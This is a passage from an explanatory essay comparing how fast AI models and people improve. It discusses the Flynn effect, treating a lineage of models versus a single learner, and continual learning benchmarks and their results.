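The crane folder could also improve exponentially, cutting her time by 20% a month, if she doubled her total practice every month. But she would have to fold her millionth crane after 20 months, when by the formula each one would take her seven seconds. A company can keep adding computers, but she has only so many hours in a day. Much of the contrast between AI's exponential improvement and people's slower improvement comes from this difference in resources, rather than from how much each gains from more practice.

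### One learner or a whole lineage?

A nine-year-old is the same person she was at four, with many of the same memories, but GPT-5 is a new model with no memory of being GPT-4. OpenAI built it with more computing power, better methods and lessons from earlier models, so the improvement partly reflects what OpenAI's researchers learned.

There are really two comparisons to make:

| | One learner | A lineage |
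|---|---|---|
| People | a child growing up | successive generations, with their schools and books |
| AI | one model, in training or in use | GPT-3, GPT-4, GPT-5 and GPT-6 |

The slogan compares successive generations of models with one growing child. It would make more sense to compare them with successive generations of people.

Average human scores on IQ tests also rose from one generation to the next, by about three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century. This trend is called the Flynn effect, after the researcher James Flynn. Test makers periodically reset the average to 100, which hides the rise. At three points a decade, an average person from 1930 would have scored about 79 by the standards of 2000.

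Few people believe that most of their great-grandparents were close to intellectually disabled, as the past rise in IQ scores would imply if taken at face value. Scores rose most on abstract puzzles, and likely causes include longer schooling, better nutrition and more experience with such problems. In several rich countries, the rise has since stopped or reversed. With AI benchmarks, too, it is unclear how much of a rise in scores reflects greater general ability.

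Successive AI models are clearly improving faster than people, though we can't calculate how many times faster because IQ points can't be converted into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Adults in 2026 are about as good at arithmetic and physics as adults were in 2020, while the best models have gone from well below most adults to far above them.

Accumulated knowledge is a more impressive human achievement than the Flynn effect. A baby born today probably starts with much the same abilities as one born in 1600, but she can learn calculus at school, which nobody in 1600 could. She doesn't have to rediscover it herself. If we count what humanity as a whole knows and can do, people haven't been learning slowly.

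AI's progress also comes partly from that human knowledge. Gopnik (2026), in *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, compares AI to the folk tale of stone soup, in which travellers promise to make soup from a stone and persuade the villagers to add carrots, onions and meat. AI companies are like the travellers, and the millions of people who wrote books, articles and code are like the villagers who supplied the ingredients.

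The lineage comparison also has a weakness, because the rate depends on the starting date. The GPT series began in 2018, but researchers have worked on neural networks since the 1940s. Counting those decades would make AI's average progress look much slower.

The more useful comparison depends on the question. A teacher who wants to know how learning works should compare a child with one model. Somebody choosing a career should pay more attention to the lineage, because in ten years she'll still be one person, competing with whatever models exist then.

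Another advantage of models is that a developer can train one once and then run as many copies as it has computers for, whereas every child has to learn to read. Divided among a million copies, the 11 trillion words Llama 3 was trained on come to 11 million words per copy, about what a child in a talkative home hears in 11 months.

### What a model keeps

A model can also learn after its release. If we explain an invented word or a new card game in a conversation, a good model can use the word or play the game straight away. Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games this way. It wrote down their rules as logical statements and invented its own shorthand to keep track of the pieces.

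This learning doesn't normally change the model. If somebody starts the same game in a new conversation without the notes, Astra has to learn it from the beginning again, whereas the people who played in San Francisco would probably remember something the next day.

Continual learning is the ability to keep improving from one task to the next. Developers can't simply train a model on each day's work, because training on new material can damage what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A model can save notes instead, which avoids that damage, but it still has to find the right ones and apply them to a different problem.

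Agents are still not very good at learning from experience. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested frontier models on sequences of tasks, including programming, forecasting epidemics and playing strategy games. It measured how much each system improved with experience, separately from how good it was at the start. A system that goes from 40% to 60% has learned more on this measure than one that goes from 80% to 82%, although the second is better at the job.

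The agents often drew too much from the latest thing they had seen, or failed to reuse what they had learned earlier. Special memory systems didn't fix this. Leaving the earlier work in the prompt gave better results.

The problem has attracted a lot of attention in 2026. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) lists several new tests, including one in which agents forecast world events as they receive news in chronological order. Its own test gives agents a series of machine-learning projects and checks whether earlier projects change where agents start on later ones, what they try and how well they do. EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026) describes a transcript of an investor meeting in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, apparently called continual learning central to the company's research. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed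 that the transcript is genuine.

For now, a model that has to learn a job over many months depends on a growing set of notes. Keeping them all in the prompt works only until they are longer than the model can process at once.
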